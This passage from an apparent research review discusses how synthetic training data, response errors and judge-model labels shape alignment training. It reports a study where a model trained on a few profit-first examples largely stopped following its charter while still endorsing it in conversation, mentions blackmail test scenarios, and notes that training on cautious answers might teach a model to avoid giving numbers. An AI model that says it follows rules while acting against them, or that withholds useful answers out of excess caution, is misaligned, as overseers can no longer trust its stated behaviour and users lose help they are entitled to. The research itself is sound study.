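Claude Sonnet 4 wrote this data and was also the model trained on it, so the improvement came from giving the same model better instructions and a second attempt rather than from using a stronger generator. In BARE's maths tests, too, revision by a strong model helped more than changing the drafter. Kutasov and colleagues didn't test other revisers, so a stronger or better-aligned one might have done better. They expect newer models could combine some of the steps.

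The student also learns from the responses how confident to sound. In one example, which the researchers chose at random, a power grid's security architect asks how much network capacity automated defences should be able to affect without human approval. Claude declines to recommend a number because it doesn't know the grid well enough, then explains how the architect's colleagues could decide. This response is a good example of matching confidence to knowledge, but a student trained only on such answers might learn to avoid numbers altogether. The researchers didn't measure the student's calibration.

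Errors in responses can outweigh many good documents. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* with a fictional task in which a model assigns ships to trade routes. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents about a charter of rules, then on 8,192 examples in which following the charter was also the most profitable choice. In new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When they replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that put profit before the charter, the figure dropped to 13%, although in conversation the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

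The 164 examples all erred in the same direction, so random mistakes would presumably do less harm. But a generator with a consistent bias also errs in one direction. A developer with a limited budget should probably spend more on checking responses than on checking documents.

Baines and colleagues also found that models learned a rule less well from documents that only described it than from ones that also showed someone applying it. The quality of the behaviour shown therefore matters in documents too, which is another reason to have a well-aligned model write or revise the passages that show it.

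### Preference labels

For labels, correctness and calibration matter more than the judge's own variety, as long as it recognises good answers unlike those it would write.

Kutasov and colleagues tried filtering the transcripts with the reward model that Anthropic used for RLHF, which they call a preference model. This worked even less well than filtering with the judge model. They suspect that the preference model, like Claude at the time, was "not well calibrated on what appropriate behavior looks like" in these situations.

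They seem to mean that the model gave high scores to the wrong responses, though they don't report a calibration error. If the scores were wrong in this way, temperature scaling would not have helped. The judge model had an easier task because it only had to decide whether the assistant had taken the harmful option, while the preference model had to rate overall quality, probably in situations unlike most of its training data. For unfamiliar cases, asking a model a narrow question may therefore be safer than asking it for a general score.

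Song lists other biases in judge models, which tend to favour responses from their own model family, longer responses, and whichever response comes first. Developers can use a judge from a different family, correct for length and show each pair in both orders. If a judge gives response A an 80% chance of being better when A comes first and 60% when it comes second, the average of 70% is a better label than either. Combining judges from several companies also averages out some errors, but not those that the judges share, such as a preference for confident or typical text.

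None of these 2026 reports describes using a base model's probabilities as labels, as Constitutional AI did, but that approach may still be worth testing on questions where people disagree. With either kind of judge, the most useful check is to compare its labels with a sample of human judgments on the same kind of case. Checking calibration on exam questions would not have revealed that a preference model misjudged blackmail scenarios.
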